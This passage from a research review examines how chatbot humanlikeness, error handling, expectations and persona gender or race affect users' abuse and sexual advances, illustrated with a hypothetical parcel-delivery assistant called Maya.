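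Larger differences in humanlikeness do seem to affect mind attribution. Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond human-likeness*, had 42 people play games against a human, a humanoid robot, a more mechanical robot and a computer algorithm while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The more human the opponent, the more mind the players attributed to it. In an exploratory analysis, how social the opponent seemed mattered at least as much as how human it looked. The gap between a person and an algorithm is far wider than the gap between Maya and a text box, which may be why the two experiments had different results.

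Maya's cues might make her seem human enough to be worth insulting or flirting with, but not enough to make the parcel company's customers worry about her feelings. The experiment on humanlike design didn't measure abuse, so it can't show whether this happens. It does show that a higher humanlikeness rating isn't evidence that users think the chatbot has a mind.

### Experiments that measured aggression towards robots

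*Mindless Robots get Bullied* (Keijsers and Bartneck, 2018) reports an online experiment in which people saw a virtual robot that was either more or less humanlike. The researchers primed some participants to feel powerful, then measured how aggressively all participants spoke to the robot. They had expected feeling powerful to make people see less of a mind in the robot, because it does so between humans, but it didn't.

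People who attributed less mind to the robot responded more aggressively, while the robot's humanlikeness did not in itself predict aggression. However, when participants felt powerful, the less humanlike robot received significantly less abuse than the other robots. Among participants who weren't primed, attributions of mind didn't predict aggression towards that robot.

The researchers assigned the robot's appearance and the feelings of power, but not the amount of mind that each participant saw, so the link with mind attribution doesn't establish that a persona with apparent feelings would be safer. People who dislike robots might both deny that they have minds and insult them. People might also see less of a mind in a robot to excuse having insulted it.

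The link isn't stable either. In *Teaching Robots a Lesson* (Keijsers, Kazmi and colleagues, 2019), people trained a small humanoid robot called Nao to recognise emotions in photographs of faces. The analysis included 143 participants who worked online with an animated version and 74 who worked with the real robot in a laboratory. After each of the robot's answers, participants set its energy supply anywhere from 0 to 100. Lower energy dimmed its lights and slurred its speech. The researchers treated low settings after wrong answers as harsh punishment.

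Some participants first watched a video that ended with 20 seconds about robots taking jobs and famous people's warnings about artificial intelligence. Others watched the same video without that ending. Participants were also assigned to be either teachers, who judged the answers themselves, or assistants, who had to follow an answer key.

Assistants who attributed more mind to the robot punished it less if they hadn't seen the warning, and more if they had. For the animated robot, someone who attributed one standard deviation more mind than average would have left it about 8 points more energy without the warning and 5 to 6 points less with it. The researchers' explanation is that a clever robot seems more dangerous once people are thinking about robots as a threat. Among teachers, the link between attributed mind and punishment largely disappeared.

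This result calls for caution. Participants who saw the warning didn't report feeling more threatened on a questionnaire, so it's unclear what the video changed. The researchers measured mind attribution only after the punishments. They had also told people to give the robot feedback by adjusting its energy, which is very different from a customer spontaneously swearing at Maya. Still, if 20 seconds of video can reverse the link, the parcel company shouldn't assume that the link runs in the same direction for customers who are curious about AI and customers who fear for their jobs.

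Participants were generally gentler with the real robot than with the animated one. Group averages for energy after a mistake ranged from 50 to 59 for the real robot and from 37 to 47 for the animation. A chatbot is more like the animation, so laboratory studies with physical robots could underestimate how badly people treat chatbots. However, the difference may have as much to do with the participants as with the robot. The online participants were paid workers with an average age of 40, while the laboratory participants came mainly through a university campus and averaged about 28.

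### Telling people that a robot has a mind

In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers and colleagues manipulated mind attribution directly by writing two descriptions of the same robot. In one, the robot could remember faces, get upset and feel proud of its past performances. In the other, it stored and retrieved faces, imitated being upset and felt nothing.

They first ran an online experiment in which 193 people read one of the descriptions and then an account of somebody mistreating the robot, for example by insulting it or switching it off against its wishes. Those who had read that the robot could think and feel condemned the mistreatment slightly more (3.27 versus 2.96 on a seven-point scale). The researchers also varied whether the robot protested. Both emotional and unemotional protests seemed to increase disapproval, but the comparisons between individual versions weren't statistically significant.

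For a second experiment, the researchers adapted the descriptions to Vector, a palm-sized robot that chirps and shows expressions with its eyes, and tested them on 51 people. Those who read that Vector had a mind rated its capacity to think and feel at 2.64 out of 5, compared with 1.90 among those who read that it had none. The descriptions therefore affected ratings as intended, though even the higher rating was modest.

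In the experiment itself, 67 people read one of the descriptions and spent ten minutes with the robot. They gave it friendly commands, but they also called it a bad robot, held it in the air and shook it upside down, and it reacted as if unhappy. Again, those who had read that Vector had a mind disapproved more of such treatment (3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.57).

Participants then picked one of four reviews, supposedly for display next to Vector at the laboratory's open day. Two were condescending, including one with the line "He knows he's just a silly little robot". The researchers counted choosing either of these as humiliating Vector. Participants who believed Vector had a mind were no less likely to choose a condescending review.

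This experiment is the best available test of whether people abuse a machine less when they perceive it as having a mind, but it can't rule out that they do. With only 33 people in one group and 34 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if the reduction was at least as large as a drop from 50% to about 18% in the share of people choosing a condescending review. A smaller but still useful effect could easily have gone undetected.

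Choosing a review is also a mild and ambiguous form of mistreatment. The other condescending review called Vector "an adorable robot companion", so some people may have chosen it out of affection. That would explain why people who chose a condescending review disapproved of mistreating Vector more than the others did. Keijsers and colleagues suggest a comparison with pets, which people want to protect from harm but don't treat as equals.

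How much people disapprove of abuse is a poor measure of how likely they are to commit it. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed people videos of somebody abusing a robot or a human in identical ways, and found no significant difference in how immoral they thought it was. That result doesn't imply that people are equally likely to abuse a robot and a human.

Keijsers and colleagues review earlier robot studies, whose results conflict in much the same way. In one experiment, people hesitated longer before switching off an expressive robot when it had been both intelligent and agreeable. In another, people hesitated longer before switching off a robot that begged to stay on if it had not been sociable beforehand. Researchers in Japan interviewed children who had abused a robot in a shopping centre. Most of the children saw it as more like a human than a machine,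 and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings, but they abused it anyway.

### Which claims survive

The table lists the main studies by what the researchers varied and what they measured. "Observed" means that they didn't assign it.

| Study | What varied | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleverbot conversations, 2021 | Humanlike behaviour (observed) | Abusive and sexual comments to the chatbot | More humanlike, more of both |
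| Park and colleagues | Perceived humanness (observed) | Reported offensive words about other people and groups | More humanlike, more offensive words |
| Hill, Ford and Farreras, 2015 | Human or Cleverbot as partner (observed) | Profanity | More with Cleverbot |
| Zhang and Yu | Human agent or chatbot (observed) | Politeness | Less with chatbots |
| *Mindless Robots get Bullied* | Robot's humanlikeness and feelings of power (assigned); mind attribution (observed) | Verbal abuse of a virtual robot | No effect of humanlikeness in itself; less mind, more abuse |
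| *Teaching Robots a Lesson* | Warning video and role (assigned); mind attribution (observed) | Cutting a robot's energy | More mind, milder punishment without the warning and harsher with it, among assistants |
| *Pay Them No Mind* | Description of the robot's mind (assigned) | Disapproval of mistreatment | More mind, more disapproval |
| The same | The same | Choosing a condescending review | No detectable change |

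The best-supported claim is that people are less polite to machines than to other people, and it holds in very different settings. But it concerns whether people believe they are talking to a machine or a person, and the parcel company can't make customers believe that Maya is human without deceiving them.

The claim that a more humanlike chatbot attracts more abuse has much weaker support. It rests mainly on the Cleverbot conversations, where the abuse could have caused the humanlike behaviour. Experiments with chatbots support it only under some conditions. For instance, *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) found no increase in aggression towards a humanlike chatbot that worked without errors. The opposite claim, that a humanlike chatbot is safer because users will feel for it, holds for what people say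 they disapprove of. But these experiments did not clearly show that telling people a machine had a mind made them behave better.

The evidence on sexual advances is even thinner. Only the Cleverbot researchers counted sexual comments separately, so these studies don't show that humanlikeness causes sexual advances. None of them measured adversarial probing. Even researchers who vary a chatbot's cues carefully often measure something other than abuse. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) presented the chatbot as either "AI-Bot-002" with a robotic picture or "Jamie" with a cartoon silhouette seen from behind, which avoided any hint of gender, ethnicity or facial expression. The researchers varied its emotional language and emojis separately, which would be useful to a company choosing individual cues. But they studied whether people would help the chatbot,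 and a persona that makes most users more helpful could still attract insults from a few.

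## Choosing humanlike cues for an assistant that makes mistakes

A customer annoyed by a late parcel will be more annoyed if the assistant gives the wrong delivery date. In 1939 the psychologist John Dollard and his colleagues argued that people become frustrated when something blocks their goals, and that frustration can lead to aggression. Riquel (2022), in a thesis on imperfect chatbots, gives the example of BabyBot, a childlike chatbot that learned to talk from its users. Users insulted it when it didn't answer or reacted unexpectedly.

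On this account, Maya's humanlike cues could change how frustrated the customer becomes after an error, how readily he turns that frustration on her, and how offensive he is when he does. If Maya makes no errors, the cues should matter much less.

### Chatbots with and without errors

Brendel and colleagues tested this in two online experiments (2023). Some participants used a plain chatbot, while others used a very friendly one that had a name, a gender and a picture and added emojis to its answers. According to *Stupid computer!* (2024), an account from the lead researcher's university, TU Dresden, the team expected people to be less aggressive towards the humanlike version.

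In the first experiment, with 175 participants, neither chatbot made mistakes. The humanlike design didn't increase frustration or aggression. This is reassuring, but few people are likely to insult a chatbot that has just done what they asked, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

In the second, with 201 participants, both chatbots made a series of errors. Frustration with the errors drove aggression, and impulsive people were more likely to become aggressive when frustrated. Perceived humanness affected the outcome through three pathways:

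- It directly increased frustration with the errors.
- It increased satisfaction with the service, which in turn reduced frustration.
- It made frustrated users less likely to use highly offensive words.

The first two pathways work against each other, and the overall effect on frustration depends on their relative strength:

effect of humanness on frustration = a + (b × c)

Here *a*, the direct effect of humanness on frustration, is positive. The effect of humanness on satisfaction, *b*, is also positive, and the effect of satisfaction on frustration, *c*, is negative. In an invented example, one extra point of humanness directly adds 0.3 points of frustration and 0.5 points of satisfaction, and each point of satisfaction removes 0.6 points of frustration. The total effect on frustration is 0.3 − (0.5 × 0.6), or zero. If each point of satisfaction removed only 0.4 points of frustration,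 the extra point of humanness would increase frustration by 0.1 points. If it removed 0.8 points, frustration would fall by 0.1 points.

The parcel company could therefore find that Maya and the text box receive equal numbers of insults even though Maya's cues have two opposing effects. But if a parcel is lost and nothing Maya says can satisfy the customer, only the direct increase in frustration may remain.

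The evidence is stronger for some pathways than for others. Brendel and colleagues assigned the chatbot's design but only measured people's satisfaction and frustration. Frustrated people may give lower satisfaction ratings, which would make satisfaction seem more protective than it is. A similar bias is less likely to explain the direct increase in frustration. Riquel cites earlier studies in which a chatbot's failures made it seem less human, which would tend to link frustration with *lower* humanness.

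The third pathway concerns how severe the abuse is. *F\*\*\* You!* (Riquel, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) appears to be an earlier report of the same 201-person experiment. In it, highly impulsive users tended to insult an erring chatbot severely. A humanlike design might therefore soften the worst messages even if it doesn't reduce their number. But if about 10% of the participants were aggressive, the usual figure for chatbots, the evidence on offensive words would have come from only about 20 people. The parcel company would also struggle to check this result in its own logs, since labellers often disagree about severity.

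### How the assistant handles the error

Frustration doesn't fully determine whether people become abusive. In an earlier experiment, *You are an Idiot!* (Brendel, Greve and colleagues, 2020), 169 people were asked to book a tyre change with "Gerd Müller", a car dealership's chatbot with a man's photograph. The chatbot first offered an appointment more than a year away, on a Sunday at 11 p.m. When the user declined, it asked for a better date, rejected the user's suggestion, and then offered a suitable one.

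The researchers gave the chatbot three ways of speaking but kept its name and photograph the same. The helpful version said "please" and asked for another date. The apologetic version said it was "terribly sorry" and admitted to making many mistakes. The third version blamed the user, using phrases such as "Because you were unable to accept my first appointment offer".

| Manner | Frustration (1–8) | Perceived humanness (1–8) | Users who were abusive |
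|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3.81 | 3.96 | 0% |
| Apologetic | 3.72 | 4.26 | 17% |
| Blaming | 4.15 | 2.79 | 38% |

Frustration didn't differ significantly between the three groups, but abuse did. As one might expect, people were rude to the chatbot that blamed them. More surprisingly, about ten of the apologetic version's 59 users were abusive, compared with none of the helpful version's 54, even though people found the apologetic version about as human and no more frustrating. Maya's apology for the late parcel may be less safe than it seems, at least if she keeps apologising and criticising herself.

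These percentages probably overstate serious abuse. One researcher did all the coding, and counted sarcasm, irony and deliberate capital letters as abuse, along with insults. Participants also weren't really trying to get new tyres for a car. The humanness score included ratings of the chatbot's competence and politeness, so the blaming version's low score may mostly reflect its rudeness. Still, the experiment suggests that an assistant's wording just after an error can affect abuse even when its name and face stay the same.

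### Angry customers and raised expectations

Raised expectations are the most likely explanation for the direct pathway from humanness to frustration. A customer who meets Maya may expect her to do what a member of staff could, and be more disappointed when she can't. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on customers who were already angry.

The researchers first analyzed 461,689 chats between customers and a European telecom company's chatbot, recorded in 2016 and 2017. The chatbot had a name, a cartoon picture of a young woman and a profile page listing her likes and dislikes. Every customer saw the same design, so the researchers used how often customers typed the chatbot's name as a proxy for humanlikeness. They measured anger from the words customers used. Among customers who showed no anger, using the name had no significant relationship with satisfaction.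 Among customers who showed anger, those who used the name more were less satisfied.

This is weak evidence about design. Customers used the name about three times per hundred chats and rated only 7.5% of chats. An angry customer might also type "well done, Maya" sarcastically because the chat has gone badly. The researchers adjusted for who left ratings and for how well the chatbot understood each customer, but they couldn't assign anyone to a plainer chatbot.

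In four experiments, participants imagined having trouble with a camera they needed for a trip, then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a picture and said "I". The researchers chose a name and pictures that people considered neither male nor female. To make participants angry, they added shipping delays or wasted research to the story, along with time on hold and transfers between representatives.

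| Participants and situation | Outcome | Plain | Humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Satisfaction (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Neutral | Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.44 (not significant) |
| Angry, problem unresolved | Rating of the company (1–7) | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Angry | Intention to buy (1–7) | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| Angry, no warning about limits | Rating of the company (1–7) | 4.63 | 3.90 |
| Angry, warned about limits | Rating of the company (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.32 (not significant) |

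Anger seems to matter more than unhappiness in general. In another experiment, participants who were made sad instead of angry were *more* satisfied with Jamie than with the plain version (2.53 versus 1.90).

Two of the experiments measured expectations directly. In one, participants rated beforehand how much they expected the chatbot to do. They expected more of Jamie (5.50 out of 7) than of the other version (4.94), but afterwards they judged the two equally effective, so Jamie had disappointed them more. This happened to calm participants as well as angry ones, but the researchers think anger makes people want to punish somebody for the disappointment. This explanation is less certain, because their test of whether expectations mattered more to angry people than to calm ones wasn't statistically significant.

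In the last experiment, all the participants were angry, and half of them first read a message saying that the chatbot would do its best but was "just a bot", so they shouldn't get their hopes too high. The message lowered expectations of Jamie to the same level as for the plain version, and Jamie no longer harmed the company's rating. However, the plain version without the warning still had the highest average rating.

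Crolic and colleagues' results matter here because of the satisfaction pathway, but they aren't evidence about abuse. A customer can leave one star without swearing, and participants answered many of the chatbot's questions from drop-down menus, which gave them little chance to be rude. Brendel and colleagues found that humanness reduced frustration by making people more satisfied. If it makes angry customers less satisfied, *b* in the formula becomes negative and both pathways increase frustration. With the invented numbers used earlier, the net effect would change from zero to an increase of 0.6. Researchers would have to count insults from angry customers to find out whether this happens.

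### When humanlike cues soften a failure

Other experiments suggest that people are more forgiving of a humanlike chatbot. In *Artificial Normality*, Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) predict that if a chatbot seems human, a minor mistake should seem normal and users should be less inclined to ask what caused it. Two experiments generally supported this. Perceived humanness made errors seem more normal, made users less likely to look for a cause, and protected their satisfaction. The researchers conclude that humanlike design is most important for chatbots that are likely to make errors, such as those run by language models, and less important for those that follow reliable scripts.

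This doesn't mean that a company should add mistakes to make its assistant seem human. Riquel found that people don't perceive deliberately humanlike errors as human, and advises against them. Making real errors seem normal can also harm customers. If they don't ask why Maya got a date wrong, they may trust the next wrong date too and spend a day at home waiting for a parcel that isn't coming.

Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, found a benefit from humanlike cues even when the chatbot failed completely. In three experiments, participants looked at pictures of a chat in which somebody tried and failed to make a booking, then rated how much they would avoid the company, from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, 286 business students were least inclined to avoid a restaurant after a human failed (5.31), more inclined after a humanlike chatbot failed (5.62), and most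 inclined after a plain chatbot failed (5.95).

The type of chatbot mattered mainly when the booking was important. In the third experiment, 176 hospital outpatients in South Asia imagined trying to book a follow-up appointment. When they imagined having had bypass surgery the week before, they were far more likely to avoid the hospital after a plain chatbot failed than after a humanlike one did (5.07 against 3.04). When they imagined having a minor toothache, the difference was small and not significant.

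The researchers also compared a brisk style with a sociable one that included phrases such as "Yes, Dear. Happy to help." The humanlike chatbot did better than the plain one only when both were sociable. Kuanr and colleagues recommend a sociable style for humanlike chatbots, but their averages for the hospital suggest that the style mainly hurt the plain one. The humanlike chatbot did about as well with either style (3.34 for sociable, 3.58 for brisk), while the plain one did much worse when it was sociable (5.27, against 3.87 for brisk). People may have disliked being called "Dear" by something with no name or face. This is a reason for the parcel company not to give the text box Maya's small talk without the rest of her persona.

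These experiments didn't measure abuse either. Participants judged somebody else's conversation for a minute and had no opportunity to swear at the chatbot.

### Anger, severity and expectations

These studies give conflicting advice. *Artificial Normality* recommends more humanlike cues for chatbots that are likely to make errors, whereas Crolic and colleagues recommend fewer wherever customers tend to be angry. Customers' state when they arrive explains some of the conflict. Jamie's disadvantage appeared among people who had already been put on hold and passed around, not among those who were calm or sad. Kuanr and colleagues' participants imagined a failed booking, but had not been put on hold or passed around first. The customer with his third late parcel is much more like Crolic and colleagues' angry participants.

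The severity of the error probably matters too. A customer might forgive Maya for misreading a postcode, since anyone could do that, but still expect her to find the parcel. *Artificial Normality* concerns minor errors like this, while Jamie left the customer's problem unresolved. When Jamie did solve the problem, even angry participants rated the company no lower than they did with the plain version. But severity can't explain everything, because the chatbots in Kuanr and colleagues' experiments failed completely, and the humanlike one helped most when the stakes were highest.

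Expectations may explain that result. People who see a picture of a whole failed chat have little time to expect the chatbot's help, whereas Crolic and colleagues' participants had to explain their problem and answer questions before learning they would have to wait for a representative. This explanation is only plausible, because none of these experiments varied anger, severity and expectations together.

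Better technology changes which errors are likely, but it doesn't remove the problem. Crolic and colleagues thought that expectations might stop mattering once chatbots were good enough to meet them. A current language model will usually understand a question about a parcel, but it may not be authorised to redirect the van. If Maya converses as fluently as a member of staff, customers could expect her to have the same powers.

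### Matching the cues to the job

The parcel company should decide how humanlike to make its assistant for each task, based on how often the assistant succeeds and how angry customers are likely to be. Maya is reasonable for tracking parcels if the records are accurate and most customers are calm. The text box is safer for complaints and lost parcels, and Crolic and colleagues suggest plain chatbots for complaint centres. They also suggest detecting anger early in a chat and adjusting the chatbot in response. That is riskier, because the software will misread some customers, and suddenly removing Maya's name and face might annoy people further.

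If the company uses Maya for difficult tasks, she should state her limits before the customer explains the problem. Crolic and colleagues tested a general warning, but a specific one seems more useful: "I can tell you where your parcel is, but I can't change the delivery date." They mention a weather chatbot that told people it was good at talking about the weather but not so good at other things. They also cite companies that did the opposite, such as T-Mobile Austria, whose chatbot Tinka supposedly had an IQ of 18,456. Boasts like this raise expectations that the assistant then has to meet.

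Customers also need another way to get help when the assistant fails at a task. The frustration account implies that removing the obstacle should work better than making the assistant more charming, and Jamie's disadvantage disappeared when the problem was solved. A vague promise of help is probably not enough, since the chats in the experiments where Jamie did harm ended with a message that a representative would be in touch. An immediate transfer to someone who can redirect the van would be better, though it costs more, and Crolic and colleagues point out that human agents often have limited powers too. None of these studies tested whether a transfer reduces abuse.

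The company can check its choice by comparing abuse before and after the assistant's first error in each chat. If Maya receives more abuse than the text box only after errors, her cues are probably making failures more frustrating, and the company should make her more reliable or use her for fewer tasks. If the extra abuse starts in the opening messages, before any error, frustration with her errors can't be the cause. The company should look at calm and angry customers separately, judging anger from the first message because the chat itself may affect later ones. It shouldn't rely on average satisfaction, which could rise because Maya pleases the many customers with simple questions, even while those with lost parcels become more abusive.

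## Choosing a name, face, voice and gender

A customer who asks Maya in his first message whether she is single is probably reacting to her name and photograph, which present her as a young woman. She hasn't yet made an error that could have prompted the question. Gender is the cue researchers have studied most in connection with sexual advances. It is hard to separate from the rest of a persona, because a name, face or voice usually implies a gender.

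New Statesman (2021) reports that users abused an Alexa chatbot with a female persona, built by Verena Rieser's team at Heriot-Watt University. Some of the abuse came from frustration with the software, but the team also saw severe gender-based abuse. Some users opened with gender-based abuse, and others switched to it suddenly in the middle of a normal conversation.

### Male, female and robot chatbots

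*I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners* (De Angeli and Brahnam, 2008), a well-known study of chat logs, can't show whether gender matters because it covered only one chatbot, Jabberwacky, and had no male, female or ungendered version to compare it with. It is the source of the figures given earlier, about 10% for abusive language and 11% for sexual content. Its results are more informative about probing. Users kept trying to work out who was the human and who was the machine, and they tested how well Jabberwacky could think.

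In *Gender affordances of conversational agents*, Brahnam and De Angeli (2012) compared genders using logs from nine chatbots: three with male bodies, three with female bodies, one male and one female without a body, and one that looked like a robot. They compiled a dictionary of English sexual slang and derogatory terms to count sexual and abusive language. The female chatbots received more sexual attention, both explicit and implied, more swear words and more negative stereotyping than the male ones. Gender affected how people spoke to the chatbots more than which subjects they raised.

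This is good evidence that female chatbots received worse treatment, but weaker evidence that their gender was the reason. There were only four chatbots of each gender, however many messages each received, and they may have differed in other ways. De Angeli (2009) had already noted in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents* that designers put more effort into making female agents attractive and realistic. People looking for sexual conversation may also be more likely to choose a female chatbot.

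The most specific percentages come from a 2023 experiment cited in UTS's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026), by the law professor Ramona Vijeyarasa. In that experiment, 18% of interactions with a female agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male agent and 2% for a non-gendered robot. The article doesn't name the experiment, so it's hard to judge how reliable these figures are.

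Gender may explain only part of the difference in sexual talk. The female agent attracted nearly twice as much as the male one, but the male one attracted five times as much as the robot. The robot had no gender and presumably looked much less like a person, and either difference could have discouraged sexual remarks.

UTS also reports that the female chatbot of Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in one year. In *When users get mean, these chatbots sass back*, Dimitropoulos reports that users asked a financial chatbot from the company Cleo AI for a date about 2,000 times and for nude pictures over 1,000 times. These totals show that people proposition even chatbots meant to help them manage money. But without the number of conversations, or a male version for comparison, they can't show whether gender made any difference. Fast Company Middle East reports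 that research by Sylvie Borau did compare the two, and found that female chatbots were far more likely than male ones to receive sexual harassment and threats.

### Classroom agents

In 2008, George Veletsianos and two colleagues published a study of adolescents' conversations with a female teaching agent. It appears to be the source of the nearly 40% figure in the earlier table of published rates. Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018) report in *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* that the students' abuse of the agent was often sexual, even though the classroom was supervised. Every student talked to a female agent, so the study can't show how they would have treated a male one.

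*The Effect of Visual Gender on Abuse in Conversation with ECAs* (Silvervarg, Raukola and colleagues, 2012) compared female, male and androgynous appearances for an embodied conversational agent (ECA), a chatbot with a visible face or body. Students taught the agent and also chatted with it about things other than the lesson. The androgynous agent received less verbal abuse than the female one but more than the male one, according to the survey *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022).

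This seems to conflict with the experiment that UTS cites, in which the non-gendered agent did better than the male one. But the two experiments measured different behaviour, and "neutral" meant different things in each. An androgynous character still looks like a person, so students may wonder whether it is a boy or a girl, while a robot doesn't look like a person. A company that wants a neutral persona has to choose between the two, and the robot is probably safer if sexual advances are the main concern.

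### Race, tasks and gender labels

A photograph of Maya also suggests a race. Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues studied YouTube comments about three very humanlike female robots. Bina48 resembles a Black woman, Yangyang an Asian woman and Nadine a white woman. They also collected comments on videos of three celebrities, chosen to match the robots' apparent race and age as closely as possible. Six assistants who didn't know the hypotheses marked comments as dehumanising if they were objectifying, racist or abusive.

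| Apparent race | Dehumanising comments about the robot | Dehumanising comments about the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 42% (Bina48) | 11% (Beyoncé Knowles) |
| Asian | 36% (Yangyang) | 17% (Liu Wen) |
| White | 18% (Nadine) | 13% (Cameron Diaz) |

The share of comments that were dehumanising was about twice as high for the robots that looked Black or Asian as for the one that looked white. The figures for the human women were much closer together, so general racism on YouTube is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the researchers had only one robot and one video for each race, so Bina48 may have attracted worse comments because of how she moved or what she said. The comparison with celebrities is weaker still, since people who watch a Beyoncé interview are often fans. The commenters were also writing about the robots, whereas the parcel company's customers would be writing to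 Maya.

Comments about Yangyang were no more negative in tone than comments about Nadine, although twice as many were dehumanising. Many of the dehumanising comments were neutral or even cheerful. Chatbot monitoring software that looks for an angry tone would miss remarks like these, as well as most flirting.

A robot's apparent gender doesn't always affect how people treat it. For her master's thesis, *The Influence of Perceived Gender on Robot Abuse*, Bagchi (2023) had 64 people reward and punish a robot that looked either male or female while it solved equations and recognised emotions. She expected people to punish the female robot more harshly, but found no significant difference. People also attributed about as much mind to the female robot as to the male one. Both robots received significantly less punishment when recognising emotions than when solving equations. Bagchi and Maartje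 de Graaf published a paper on gender and robot abuse, *Task context matters*, in 2026.

If the participants were split evenly between the two robots, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. It also measured punishment that the researchers had asked participants to give. Someone who punishes male and female robots equally for a wrong answer might still flirt with only one of them. The result does suggest that a cue tested in one task may have a different effect in another, so the parcel company shouldn't assume that a persona suited to tracking will also suit complaints.

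Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it*, tested gender labels in a game. Participants exploited AI agents labelled female more than they exploited humans labelled female, and they distrusted AI agents labelled male more than humans with the same label. They acted on familiar gender stereotypes more strongly towards AI, which fits the disinhibition account, in which people bring social habits to a chatbot but feel less need to restrain them. However, exploiting a partner in a game is very different from insulting or propositioning an assistant.

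The researchers also note that people generally see female bots as more humanlike than male ones. A study that changes a chatbot's gender may therefore also change how human it seems. If Maya received more advances than a male version called Mark, the company couldn't tell whether customers were responding to her gender or to how human she seemed.

### Extra advances or redirected ones

Suppose Maya receives five times as many sexual advances as the text box. Her gender may have prompted advances from customers who would otherwise have behaved well. Or customers who would have sworn at the text box may have chosen sexual remarks instead, because Maya's photograph suggested them. These invented figures show the difference:

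| Customers per 1,000 | Text box | Maya, if advances are extra | Maya, if they are redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults only | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Sexual advances | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| All abusive customers | 22 | 30 | 22 |

A study that counts only sexual remarks would give the same result in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to count insults too, and count people as well as messages.

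There is reason to think that at least some advances would come anyway. Times Higher Education reports that Jabberwacky was programmed to avoid sexual terms, yet users still had pornographic conversations with it. De Angeli describes a user who kept up sexual talk although the chatbot never joined in and once replied by asking whether he liked cake. The earlier Twitter study by Strait and colleagues also found that people who abused robots were more abusive in general. Both of its robots looked female, so it can't show how those people would have treated a male one.

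Steve Worswick, who develops chatbots, told Dimitropoulos that his first chatbot, a teddy bear on a music website, attracted a lot of sexual attention. So did his Santa Claus chatbot. Users propositioned both Santa and Mrs Claus, and insulted Santa about his weight. These are a developer's anecdotes without any counts, so they can't show whether a female chatbot on the same sites would have received more. But they do show that a company can't expect to eliminate sexual remarks by removing a young woman's face from its chatbot.

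Users can also assign a gender to a chatbot themselves. In their paper on robots and race, Strait and colleagues cite research in which people abusing an ungendered agent began treating it as female, apparently because that made the abuse easier. If this is common, abuse sometimes leads users to see a chatbot as female. A researcher who asked users afterwards how female the chatbot seemed would then find a correlation with abuse even if nothing in its design had suggested a woman.

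But redirection can't easily explain all of Brahnam and De Angeli's results. If users had replaced insults with advances, the female chatbots should have received less swearing, but they received more. Brahnam and De Angeli also found that giving a chatbot a gender increased disinhibition. Their dictionary included sexual slang, though, so the counts of swearing and sexual attention may overlap. Visitors may also have picked the female chatbots because they wanted to misbehave, which would shift abuse from one chatbot to another without increasing the total.

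This last possibility matters less for the parcel company, because its customers come about late parcels and don't choose between Maya and the text box. If the company assigned customers to one or the other at random and Maya received more abuse in total, her persona would have caused the increase. A female persona probably prompts some new advances and changes the form of some existing abuse, but nobody has measured the proportions.

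Removing the photograph reduces the total amount of abuse if the sexual advances it attracts come on top of other abuse. If they replace ordinary insults, staff who read the transcripts will see fewer sexual remarks and more insults. Removing the photograph may still be worthwhile in that case. De Angeli suspects that female agents could prolong stereotypes about real women, and UTS raises a similar concern about users who get used to sexualising an assistant. Neither shows that this happens, but a company might reasonably prefer to avoid the risk.

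### The case for a neutral persona

A gender-neutral persona seems the obvious way to avoid sexual advances. It gives users less to flirt with, and the limited evidence suggests that it receives fewer advances than a female persona. It also avoids presenting a woman as someone whose job is to tolerate customers' behaviour.

But users may still assign a gender to a chatbot designed without one. Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* that people assign gender from very slight cues, often without noticing and while knowing that the agent is a machine. These cues include names, clothing, vocal pitch, pronouns, movements and occupations. People may also assign different genders to the same design. For example, the paper notes that the robot Pepper, whose appearance is ambiguous, may seem like a boy in Japan and a woman in the West.

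A chatbot's job can be enough to suggest a gender. Pinelli, Sarda and Bry found in *How Can I Help You?* that people expected a chatbot with no stated gender to be more masculine in stereotypically male situations and more feminine in stereotypically female ones. Bazazi and colleagues report that people typically see ChatGPT as male, but this can reverse when it emphasises abilities such as emotional support. A parcel assistant might therefore seem male when it gives delivery times and female when it comforts an upset customer.

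Most users in one study perceived commercial assistants as female and very humanlike, despite the companies' stated efforts to prevent this, according to *Designing conversational assistants to reduce gender bias*, a page from UKRI, the UK's public research funder.

These findings weaken the case for neutrality, but it still has some merit. If half of customers think the assistant is male, a quarter think it is female and the rest don't think about it, far fewer see a young woman than would with Maya's photograph. The company should check this by asking customers what gender, if any, the assistant seemed to have, and it should allow answers other than male and female. Researchers often skip this step. In a review of the field, Seaborn and colleagues found that a third of studies manipulated an agent's gender without measuring how people perceived it, so some of their "neutral" agents may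 not have seemed neutral.

Another objection is that customers will find a neutral persona, and especially a neutral voice, less comfortable or harder to understand. Companies have long defended female voices by saying that customers prefer them. University of Waterloo's *Is Alexa sexist?* reports that male voices have been less popular when users can choose. But a preference for female voices over male ones doesn't show that people dislike neutral ones. techUK's *Inclusive Conversational AI* also raises the question of how far such preferences reflect existing bias.

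The available experiments give little sign of a cost in comfort:

- In *The Effect of the Visual Gender of an Embodied Agent*, which involved 208 students in their early teens in the United States and South Korea, students were more positive about an androgynous agent than about a gendered one.
- Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026), in *The design of neutrality*, had 359 people rate nine computer-generated faces that looked masculine, feminine or neutral. The gender of the face alone made no significant difference to how people judged it.
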